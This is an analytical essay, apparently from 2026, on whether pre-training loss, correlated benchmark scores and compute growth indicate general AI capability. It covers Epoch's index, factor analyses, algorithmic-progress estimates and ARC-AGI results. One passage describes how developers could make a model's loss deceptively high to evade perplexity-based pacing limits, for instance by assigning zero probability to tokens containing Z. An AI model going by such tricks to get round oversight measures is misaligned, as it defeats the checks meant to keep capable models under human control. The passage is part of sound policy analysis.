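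Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than prominent forecasts implied. Those forecasts may have been too high, so the comparison doesn't show that gains in useful work fell behind improvements in loss. But a steep loss curve doesn't guarantee equally steep gains in everyday work.

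There is also no agreed way to convert a fall in loss into an amount of intelligence. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that someone who scores six out of ten on a maths exam isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores four. The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is nearly twice the fall from 0.99 to 0.91, but the gain in ability may have been more or less than twice as large.

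### Abilities matched to loss afterwards

Pachocki matched abilities to losses after OpenAI had built the models. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who commented that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the graph. With so few pairings, listing the abilities by date will also put them roughly in order of loss. Mowshowitz accepts that lower loss and better mathematics went together, but asks how much of the connection comes from everything in AI improving over time.

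The mathematical results are better evidence than the other pairings because they allow a before-and-after comparison on the same kind of task. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and Pachocki says that groundbreaking results began once the company switched to the model at 0.76, with one solution after another appearing in a single Slack thread. The upgrade may also have brought different post-training or longer reasoning, so the lower loss may not fully explain the improvement.

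Other companies' results could help settle this. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credits Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and reports that Google's models were also producing proofs. Pachocki's reading would be more convincing if the base models behind these results also had losses near 0.76 on OpenAI's code. If one of them produced comparable mathematics with a loss of 0.85, then a loss of 0.76 would not be a general requirement. Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other laboratories.

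Older research gives some reason to think that models with the same loss can be at a similar stage of learning. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, by Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, studied OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It found that, at a given perplexity, models of different sizes were improving most on much the same tokens. But these models belonged to one family, whereas OpenAI's record covers several years of changing methods.

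### What would count against the forecast?

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. This is candid, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because any new ability would seem to confirm it and a lack of new abilities could mean that nobody ran the right test. Even a clear success would be weak evidence, because OpenAI's models also gained many abilities while loss barely changed.

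A stronger test would list in advance a varied set of tasks that current models fail. OpenAI would then give the same post-training and inference compute to two base models, one with a prediction error of 0.76 and the other 0.69. It would count against the forecast if the second model solved no more of the tasks than the first, or if better post-training alone let the first model solve as many as the second.

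Microsoft's MAI-2 Base makes a related test possible. Suleyman reported that its loss on OpenAI's test set was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two losses can be compared directly because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test text. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), the Microsoft model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 80 billion active at a time, and was still in post-training in October. If loss is a good guide to underlying ability, the finished model should be able to roughly match GPT-5.6 Sol with comparable post-training. A large shortfall that further post-training couldn't close would be evidence against Pachocki's view. The test isn't fully independent, since Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models.

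Pachocki lists four limits of the measure. Laboratories use different test text and training data, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses gains from outside pre-training, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Whether the curve is near its end depends heavily on that floor. On OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 has removed 59% of the reducible error if the floor is 0.60, but only a third if it is 0.30. Since Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring large leaps in intelligence, a flattening curve wouldn't count against his view unless someone measured the leaps separately.

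A company could also deliberately make a model's loss a poor guide to its ability. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better, which would give them a reason to make loss look high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives any token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, a single Z in the test text would make the model's average loss infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, such as odd tokenizer changes or training data that raises loss in ways that are hard to undo. They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher,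 without any further fall in loss.

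## Do different abilities rise together because there is one general ability?

Prediction error sums up a language model in a single number. Researchers can also get a single number by combining the model's scores on many tests, because these scores tend to rise together. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and general knowledge too. If one broad ability underlies the scores, then rising test results show that ability growing, which makes the case for a path toward general capability much stronger. But scores can also rise together for other reasons.

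### From many scores to one number

A plain average of test scores is a poor way to compare models from different years, because researchers rarely run old models on new tests, and an old test stops separating models once the models all get nearly full marks. Epoch AI instead uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), adapts item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI likens the result to chess ratings, which can place players and puzzles on one scale.

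Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21:

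| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a new model scores 39% on WeirdML and nobody has tested it on any other benchmark. The formula puts its capability at about 140 and predicts a score of about 25% on ARC-AGI. With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores, without using release dates or compute figures. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

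The scale has no maximum, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out, so no value on it stands for general capability. Its steps are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing comes from the statistician's assumptions, so rises from 110 to 130 and from 130 to 150 may not be equal gains in ability.

The formula would give each model a single capability number even if the abilities behind the scores were unrelated. The evidence for one dimension is that the formula reproduces the actual scores well. Epoch AI also compared how 17 tests rank the models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about the same whether or not two tests came from the same category, such as mathematics or coding.

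### How much one component explains

Principal component analysis lets the data show how many dimensions matter. Imagine each model as a point in a space with one axis per test. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Its share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) tells us how much of the difference between models it captures. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, that share is

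(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

With ten tests, a correlation of 0 gives 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 55%, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 91%.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 base models on eight tests, ranging from common sense to programming. The models came from 21 families, each sharing a training recipe but varying in size. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the top three explained about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the scores, while the other two reflected reasoning and programming. Within a family, the score on the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families got more ability from the same compute than others.

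Psychologists have used similar methods on people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) looked for the same pattern in 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor, closely related to the first principal component, explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

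Part of this difference may come from the tests. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces random error, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac also expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, but the data supported only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

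Two later analyses, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found one dominant factor:

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
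| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages depend heavily on which models and tests the researchers chose. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that Ryan Burnell and others found three factors in 2023, the same year Ilić found one. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI. A high percentage may be partly due to the tests being too similar, a limitation that *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also acknowledges.

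### How unrelated skills can look like one ability

Suppose that two skills have nothing in common except that developers improve both by using more compute. Each gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and each score also varies at random by 5 points, independently of the other. Now compare models whose compute has a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. Compute then contributes a standard deviation of 15 points to both scores, and the correlation between them is

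15²/(15² + 5²) = 225/250 = 0.9.

The correlation is zero among models trained with equal compute, because only the independent variation remains. Yet across models trained with different amounts of compute, ten such skills would give a first component with 91% of the variance, more than Ruan and colleagues found. A large first component is therefore not enough to show that the skills have anything in common.

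The correlation also depends on how varied the models are. If their compute has a standard deviation of only half a power of ten, the same two skills correlate at 0.5. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own data. Its results for METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another of its tests covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of the other tests.

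A common factor can appear even among models with equal compute. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson objected to Spearman that tests might correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small skills. Suppose a mind has 100 independent skills of equal importance, and each test uses 50 at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though this mind has no general ability. That is close to the correlation between people's test scores. In AI models, the skills could be like the all-or-nothing pieces in the theory of Michaud and colleagues, and a better-trained model would have more of them.

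### Taking scale out of the comparison

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each test's scores by release date and using only each model's distance above or below that line. The first component's share drops from 90% to 77%, and the average remaining correlation is 0.71. This suggests that progress over time doesn't fully explain why abilities rise together, though the result is based on 19 models. Release date is also a poor substitute for compute, since a company can release a small model and a large one on the same day.

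The paper also claims that the general factor hides specialised abilities. When it removes the first component from the five test scores, the ten remaining correlations average −0.24, and seven of them are negative. But the first component is almost an equal average of the five scores, so what remains after removing it must add up to nearly zero for every model. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary by equal amounts must have an average correlation of −0.25, even if there is no trade-off between abilities, so the paper's average is not evidence of specialisation.

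*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used a much larger sample of 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. Adjusting for the number of parameters cut the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. This adjustment doesn't equalise compute, because models of the same size can train on very different amounts of text. In the two-skill example, a standard deviation in compute of about half a power of ten, or a factor of three, would be enough to produce a leftover correlation of 0.48. The remaining correlation in Kearns's data could therefore come from a common ability or from differences in training that the parameter count leaves out.

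Kearns concludes that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for scale. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance shared across tasks. When Kearns allowed for both model size and the S-shaped relation between capability and score, two large factors replaced it, explaining 41% and 36%. Allowing for the S-shape alone gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so most of the change came from the S-shape rather than the adjustment for size. The comparison also shows how much the number of "abilities" depends on the choice of formula.

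Neither study controls for training compute itself. But they suggest that part of the agreement between tests comes from some models being newer or larger, and that much of it remains after a rough adjustment for this. The next section discusses whether compute is the cause of progress.

### A useful score whatever its cause

A forecaster can reply that the cause doesn't matter as long as the score predicts something. In a primary school, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both grow with age, and it will do so for next year's pupils too. Ruan and colleagues used scores on simple tests to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Their prediction was accurate, even though they fitted their formula only to models weaker than GPT-3.5.

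Kearns's data provide a broader check. Kearns hid one of the 19 tasks at a time, used the other 18 to summarise each model in five components, and fitted a formula to the weakest 80% of scores on the hidden task. The formula then had to predict the top fifth. Its average squared error was about 1.5, compared with 3.6 for a formula that knew only each model's parameter count, and it did better on all 19 tasks. The summary therefore contains useful information that size alone does not, whatever that information represents. (It used five components, though, so this isn't a test of one general score.)

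Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations that would produce nearly the same scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because their customers want models that can do many things. Shoe size predicts children's vocabulary without affecting it, and stops predicting it once they become adults. The general score could similarly stop being predictive if developers changed what they work on.

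Epoch found some evidence in its own tests that abilities can improve separately. The first component explained about half the variance, a lower share than in the other analyses. Models scored high on a second, borderline significant component if they were good at operating computers but weaker at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch called the component "Claudiness" and took it as weak evidence that Anthropic's focus on coding agents hadn't carried over to advanced mathematics.

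Better evidence comes from comparing tests that developers have targeted with one they probably haven't. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that progress sped up on three measures after reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth, WeirdML. The first three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward a model for getting them right. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. If one ability drove results on all four measures, a faster rise in it should have appeared on WeirdML too. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before progress sped up on the other measures, so it could have missed a modest speedup.

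If the contingent explanation is right, abilities can keep rising together as long as developers can pay for the work. A forecaster who extends the general score might be right about the tasks that developers care about and badly wrong about the rest. To tell the explanations apart, Epoch suggests testing whether scores on an unusual task that models haven't trained on follow the general component. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the models have trained on.

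### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In 2019 François Chollet proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how many it has. His definition takes into account what the system already knew and how much experience it needed. Suppose two students start with the same knowledge and both score 90% in a Spanish exam, one after 50 lessons and the other after 1,000. They have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. Likewise, a model could score highly on every test in the ECI and still be inefficient at learning new skills.

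AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, is an extreme case of slow learning. The essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* notes that AlphaStar reached the top league after learning from a large collection of human games and playing 60,000 years' worth of games against itself. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of play. The essay argues that scaling can't make up for such slow learning because there isn't enough data to learn most skills this way. It also claimed in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that claim out of date.

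Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, a model sees a few examples of coloured grids, works out the rule for changing one grid into another, and applies it to a new one. In ARC-AGI-3, the model must explore a small game without instructions and learn the rules and the goal by acting. The *Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, describes this as a move from passive reasoning to adapting on the fly, and treats efficiency as part of intelligence.

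Scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and OpenAI itself reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra. That result cost $26,000 and used ARC Prize's standard software for comparing companies' models.

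These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat skills from their training data. Live Science reports that Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people, apparently in the run that scored 99.9%. So within each game, Astra learned faster than people, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure.

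But the number of actions a model takes in a game doesn't reflect how much experience it had beforehand, which Chollet's definition takes into account. A developer could first have the model practice on thousands of similar games. A low count would then show that the model had learned how to learn this kind of game. That is broader than learning a single game, but we couldn't infer from it how quickly the model would learn to negotiate a contract or repair a boiler.

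The speed of the rise is another reason for caution. At the ARC-AGI slope in Epoch's example, going from 0.50% to 62.7% would take about 28 ECI points, more than the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. The comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3 may have a steeper slope and its score depends partly on the number of actions. Still, a jump this large in six months is easier to explain if models improved at something the test particularly requires, such as keeping track of what they have already tried.

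OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled, with no change to the model, when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history so that it could continue. In one game, no leading model had got past the first of six levels with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with these settings. The low score had therefore understated what the model could do, so part of the later rise on such tests may come from better software around the models. But if general capability includes remembering one's own work, a model that needs special software to do this still lacks part of that capability.

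### Strong correlations and uneven abilities

Before OpenAI changed those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly at simple puzzle games, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, uses the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*.

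This kind of unevenness can exist alongside a very strong general factor. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in mathematics, and 11%, 6% and 1% on puzzle games. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one component explains all the differences between the models. Yet the best model fails at 89% of the games. General capability requires a single model to be good at nearly everything, which the factor can't establish because it only describes how models compare with one another.

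Ilić and Gignac distinguish two meanings of "artificial general intelligence". Most people use the term for a level of ability, usually the human level. Gignac has proposed using it instead for the pattern of correlations among abilities, as psychologists do when they speak of general intelligence in people. In that sense, a group of weak models could show general intelligence as clearly as a group of strong ones, so finding a general factor doesn't indicate how close any of them is to human ability.

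## Is compute the cause of progress, or one of several things that rose together?

Growth in compute could explain why many abilities improve at once, but other things have grown too. From one generation of models to the next, developers also improve their methods, collect better text, hire more researchers and spend more money. Similarly, a farmer who uses more fertiliser every year and also switches to better seed can't tell from his harvest alone how much of the gain came from the fertiliser.

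The controlled runs show clearly that more compute lowers loss within the range they cover, because the teams changed the scale and kept the recipe the same. For test scores, the closest thing to a controlled experiment is a family of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses three such families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. On the original scale from which Epoch AI derives its index, a tenfold increase in training compute raised their capability scores by about 0.39 units on average. The best models from all developers gained about 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold increase in compute within a family equaled about eight months of progress at the frontier.

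This is reasonable evidence that scale raises test scores as well as lowering loss, though it comes from twelve models by one company. If developers use five times as much compute each year, the same slope accounts for 0.27 of the 0.55 units, or about half, which leaves room for other causes.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually express better methods as a saving in compute. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. They call such gains algorithmic progress, and they define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Because the two multiply, their shares of the growth come from logarithms:

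compute's share = log(growth in compute) / [log(growth in compute) + log(growth in efficiency)].

Suppose again that compute grows fivefold a year. If efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and compute accounts for log 5/log 15, or 59%, of that growth on a log scale.

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found about 3× in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 6×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16× or 60×, depending on the averaging method.

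| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 15× | 59% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 30× | 47% |
| MIRI (median) | 16× | 80× | 37% |
| MIRI (weighted average) | 60× | 300× | 28% |

Depending on the row, compute is the main cause of the growth, an equal cause or a minor one, but the rows measure different things.

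Ho and colleagues used the losses of 231 language models on standard collections of text, covering 2012 to 2023. They fitted these with a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D become more effective with each calendar year Y:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Y₀ is a reference year, and the constants a and b capture any fall in loss that model size and the amount of text don't explain. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, methods would have become about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023, while compute grew about a millionfold, so compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. The paper also divides up the fall in perplexity itself, averaging over the different orders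 in which the improvements could have arrived. It attributes 81% of the fall between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to larger models and more text, and 19% to efficiency.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares an estimate like this to economists' estimates of technological progress, which are the growth in output that the measured inputs don't explain. Because the estimate is a remainder, it also includes the effect of any mistake in the formula. Ho's formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods, although some are clearly ahead of others. Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than his estimate.

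*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to avoid this problem. It relates a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k log F + b,

where k is the benefit of compute and b is the quality of the methods. A line through all models would confuse the two, because newer models tend to have more of both. The researchers therefore took k from Meta's families, where the average was 0.168, and then calculated b for the leading models. It rose by 0.297 a year. A model with that advantage can reach the same capability with log F lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

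The weak point is k. LLaMA 2 gives a rate of 4× a year, but LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×, because scores in that family rose less with compute, so more of the industry's progress must be attributed to methods. With statistical error included, the rate could be anywhere from 1× to 50× a year. If compute grows fivefold, its share of progress is then anywhere from 100% to 29%, which covers every row of the table except the last.

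MIRI measured how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it drew a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell about 2× a year at one score and about 30,000× a year at another. Epoch AI shows how comparing models released close together can produce such extremes. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a reduction of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

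Readers of the full post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which they considered inefficient for their size, had driven the result. The author reran the analysis without them, which lowered the 60× figure to 44× and left the median at 16×. He expected 20× for the following year, with a range from 2× to 200×.

A larger difficulty is that a developer who is catching up has advantages the leader lacks. It knows the goal is achievable, and it can train on text from the leading model. The cost of matching an existing ability can therefore fall much faster than methods improve at the frontier. The post makes this distinction and claims only to measure catching up, so the 28% in the table is weak evidence about what drives progress in the best models.

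How much credit better methods get also depends on the performance target. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that developers in 2019 could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made methods look less important, since the old methods could have reached it with modestly more compute. With a hard enough target, the old methods would need an enormous amount of compute, and better methods would get nearly all the credit.

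Ho's best guess is now that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. That would put compute's share of overall progress at 41%, or between 29% and 70% across the range. He calls the evidence shoddy but doubts that several approaches would all point to rapid gains by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives less weight to such agreement. It notes that three well-known estimates fall at about 3× or 4× a year, but two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model. It argues that each has a different explanation.

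### Better methods or better text?

"Algorithmic progress" also includes improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate these from improvements in algorithms. For each of several years from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text dataset. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and datasets, with compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

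At the largest compute budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The newer text came from far more of the internet, and its curators filtered it much more carefully, partly by training a program to recognise text that improves models.

Changing both at once brought an improvement of about 15× over the six years, less than the 44× that comes from multiplying the two separate gains. That is 1.57× a year, much slower than Ho's 3×. Patel and Han suggest that their runs may have been too small for some improvements to help. They also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poor text as well as good. The result is better evidence about small models than about the frontier, but it does show that a trend attributed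 to algorithms can come mostly from better training data.

### Methods that need scale

So far the accounting has treated compute and methods as separate causes whose effects multiply. That works only if a new method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption.

The researchers started with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and removed one improvement at a time. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than half. They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger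 run. Extrapolating both trends to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The switch from Kaplan's division of the budget to Chinchilla's also saves more compute in larger runs. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to a typical budget for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they got a total efficiency gain of 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. The moves to transformers and Chinchilla's split accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The apparently steady progress may therefore come largely from two discoveries that became more valuable as budgets grew.

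The extrapolation is long because their LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times larger. They also warn that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as thoroughly as they have tuned transformers, and better tuning could narrow the gap.

If they are right, there is no unique way to divide the credit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example that makes this easy to see. Suppose a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who moves from the old design at the smaller budget to the new design at the larger one multiplies effective compute by 400,000:

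- If she changes the design first, it contributes a factor of 1.1, and scaling up contributes the other 364,000. The design's share on a logarithmic scale is less than 1%.
- If she scales up first, that contributes a factor of 100,000, and the new design contributes 4. Its share is then about 11%.

Both calculations are correct. The difference is a joint effect that she gets only by doing both.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who discovers nothing new and trains the same modern design with more compute each year. The design's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so measured against the transformer there is no algorithmic progress.

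*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme formula to show what such dependence would mean. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose

capability = min(A, T) × T.

With algorithms (A) at 100 and compute (T) at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 instead increases capability to 10,000. If progress worked this way, it would slow sharply once compute stopped growing, however many good ideas researchers had.

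Davidson thinks the problem is small in practice, because companies compare their methods with the previous year's rather than with those of 2012. In another of his invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company can test the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. If the older methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5×, so the extra compute inflated the first estimate, but not by much.

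His numbers are made up, and he asks companies to publish real ones, but his argument is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. Year-by-year comparisons count the transformer's advantage once, at the scale of the year developers adopted it, and treat any later growth in that advantage as a benefit of compute. A comparison with 2012 attributes the whole advantage to better methods. The choice of comparison makes little difference over one year but a large difference over ten.

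Compute and methods also affect each other. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever methods would never have appeared if compute had stayed expensive, because researchers find them by trial and error, which takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. In the other direction, Patel and Han think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A successful model also brings in money that pays for both more compute and more research. An analysis that holds methods fixed would miss the progress that compute brings by helping researchers find better ones.

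### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) highlights two of her examples. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to a public ranking of open models and found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones.

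These cases refute the idea that the bigger model always performs better. They are weaker evidence against compute as a cause, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. By their developers' published figures, Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. The rule of six then gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama still outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, but the parameter counts alone make the difference in compute look several times larger than it was.

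The smaller models that won were also newer and used better methods and text. Hooker's examples therefore show that such improvements can outweigh a large difference in scale, but not how a larger model would have scored if Meta had trained it with Llama-3's methods and text. Meta's model families are better evidence on that question, and within them the larger models scored higher.

Parameter counts have since become even less informative. Older, "dense" models use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router that selects only a few of them for each token. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them, under 3%, for each token. It therefore does roughly as much arithmetic per token as Chinchilla, which used all 70 billion of its parameters.

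The rule of six still works for such models if N stands for the active parameters. If Microsoft had trained MAI-2 Base on 20 trillion tokens, the rule would give 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters would give 3.4 × 10²⁶, 35 times too high. But the active count isn't a good measure of ability, since the inactive experts also store knowledge and skills that the model can use on other tokens. Gundlach and colleagues treat the design as equivalent to about a doubling of compute.

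The amount of training text per parameter also varies. Patel and Han say frontier developers now train models on up to a hundred times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends for models of that size. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in training compute.

Even compute is becoming harder to count. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older language model, BERT, and needed only 3% as much compute to train. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, and including BERT's own training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute. Counting only the small model's training therefore overstates algorithmic progress, because some of the apparent improvement in method comes from the large model's compute.

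### GPT-5 and the larger run that didn't happen

GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the view that compute drives progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it is a better model. Transformer reports that each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

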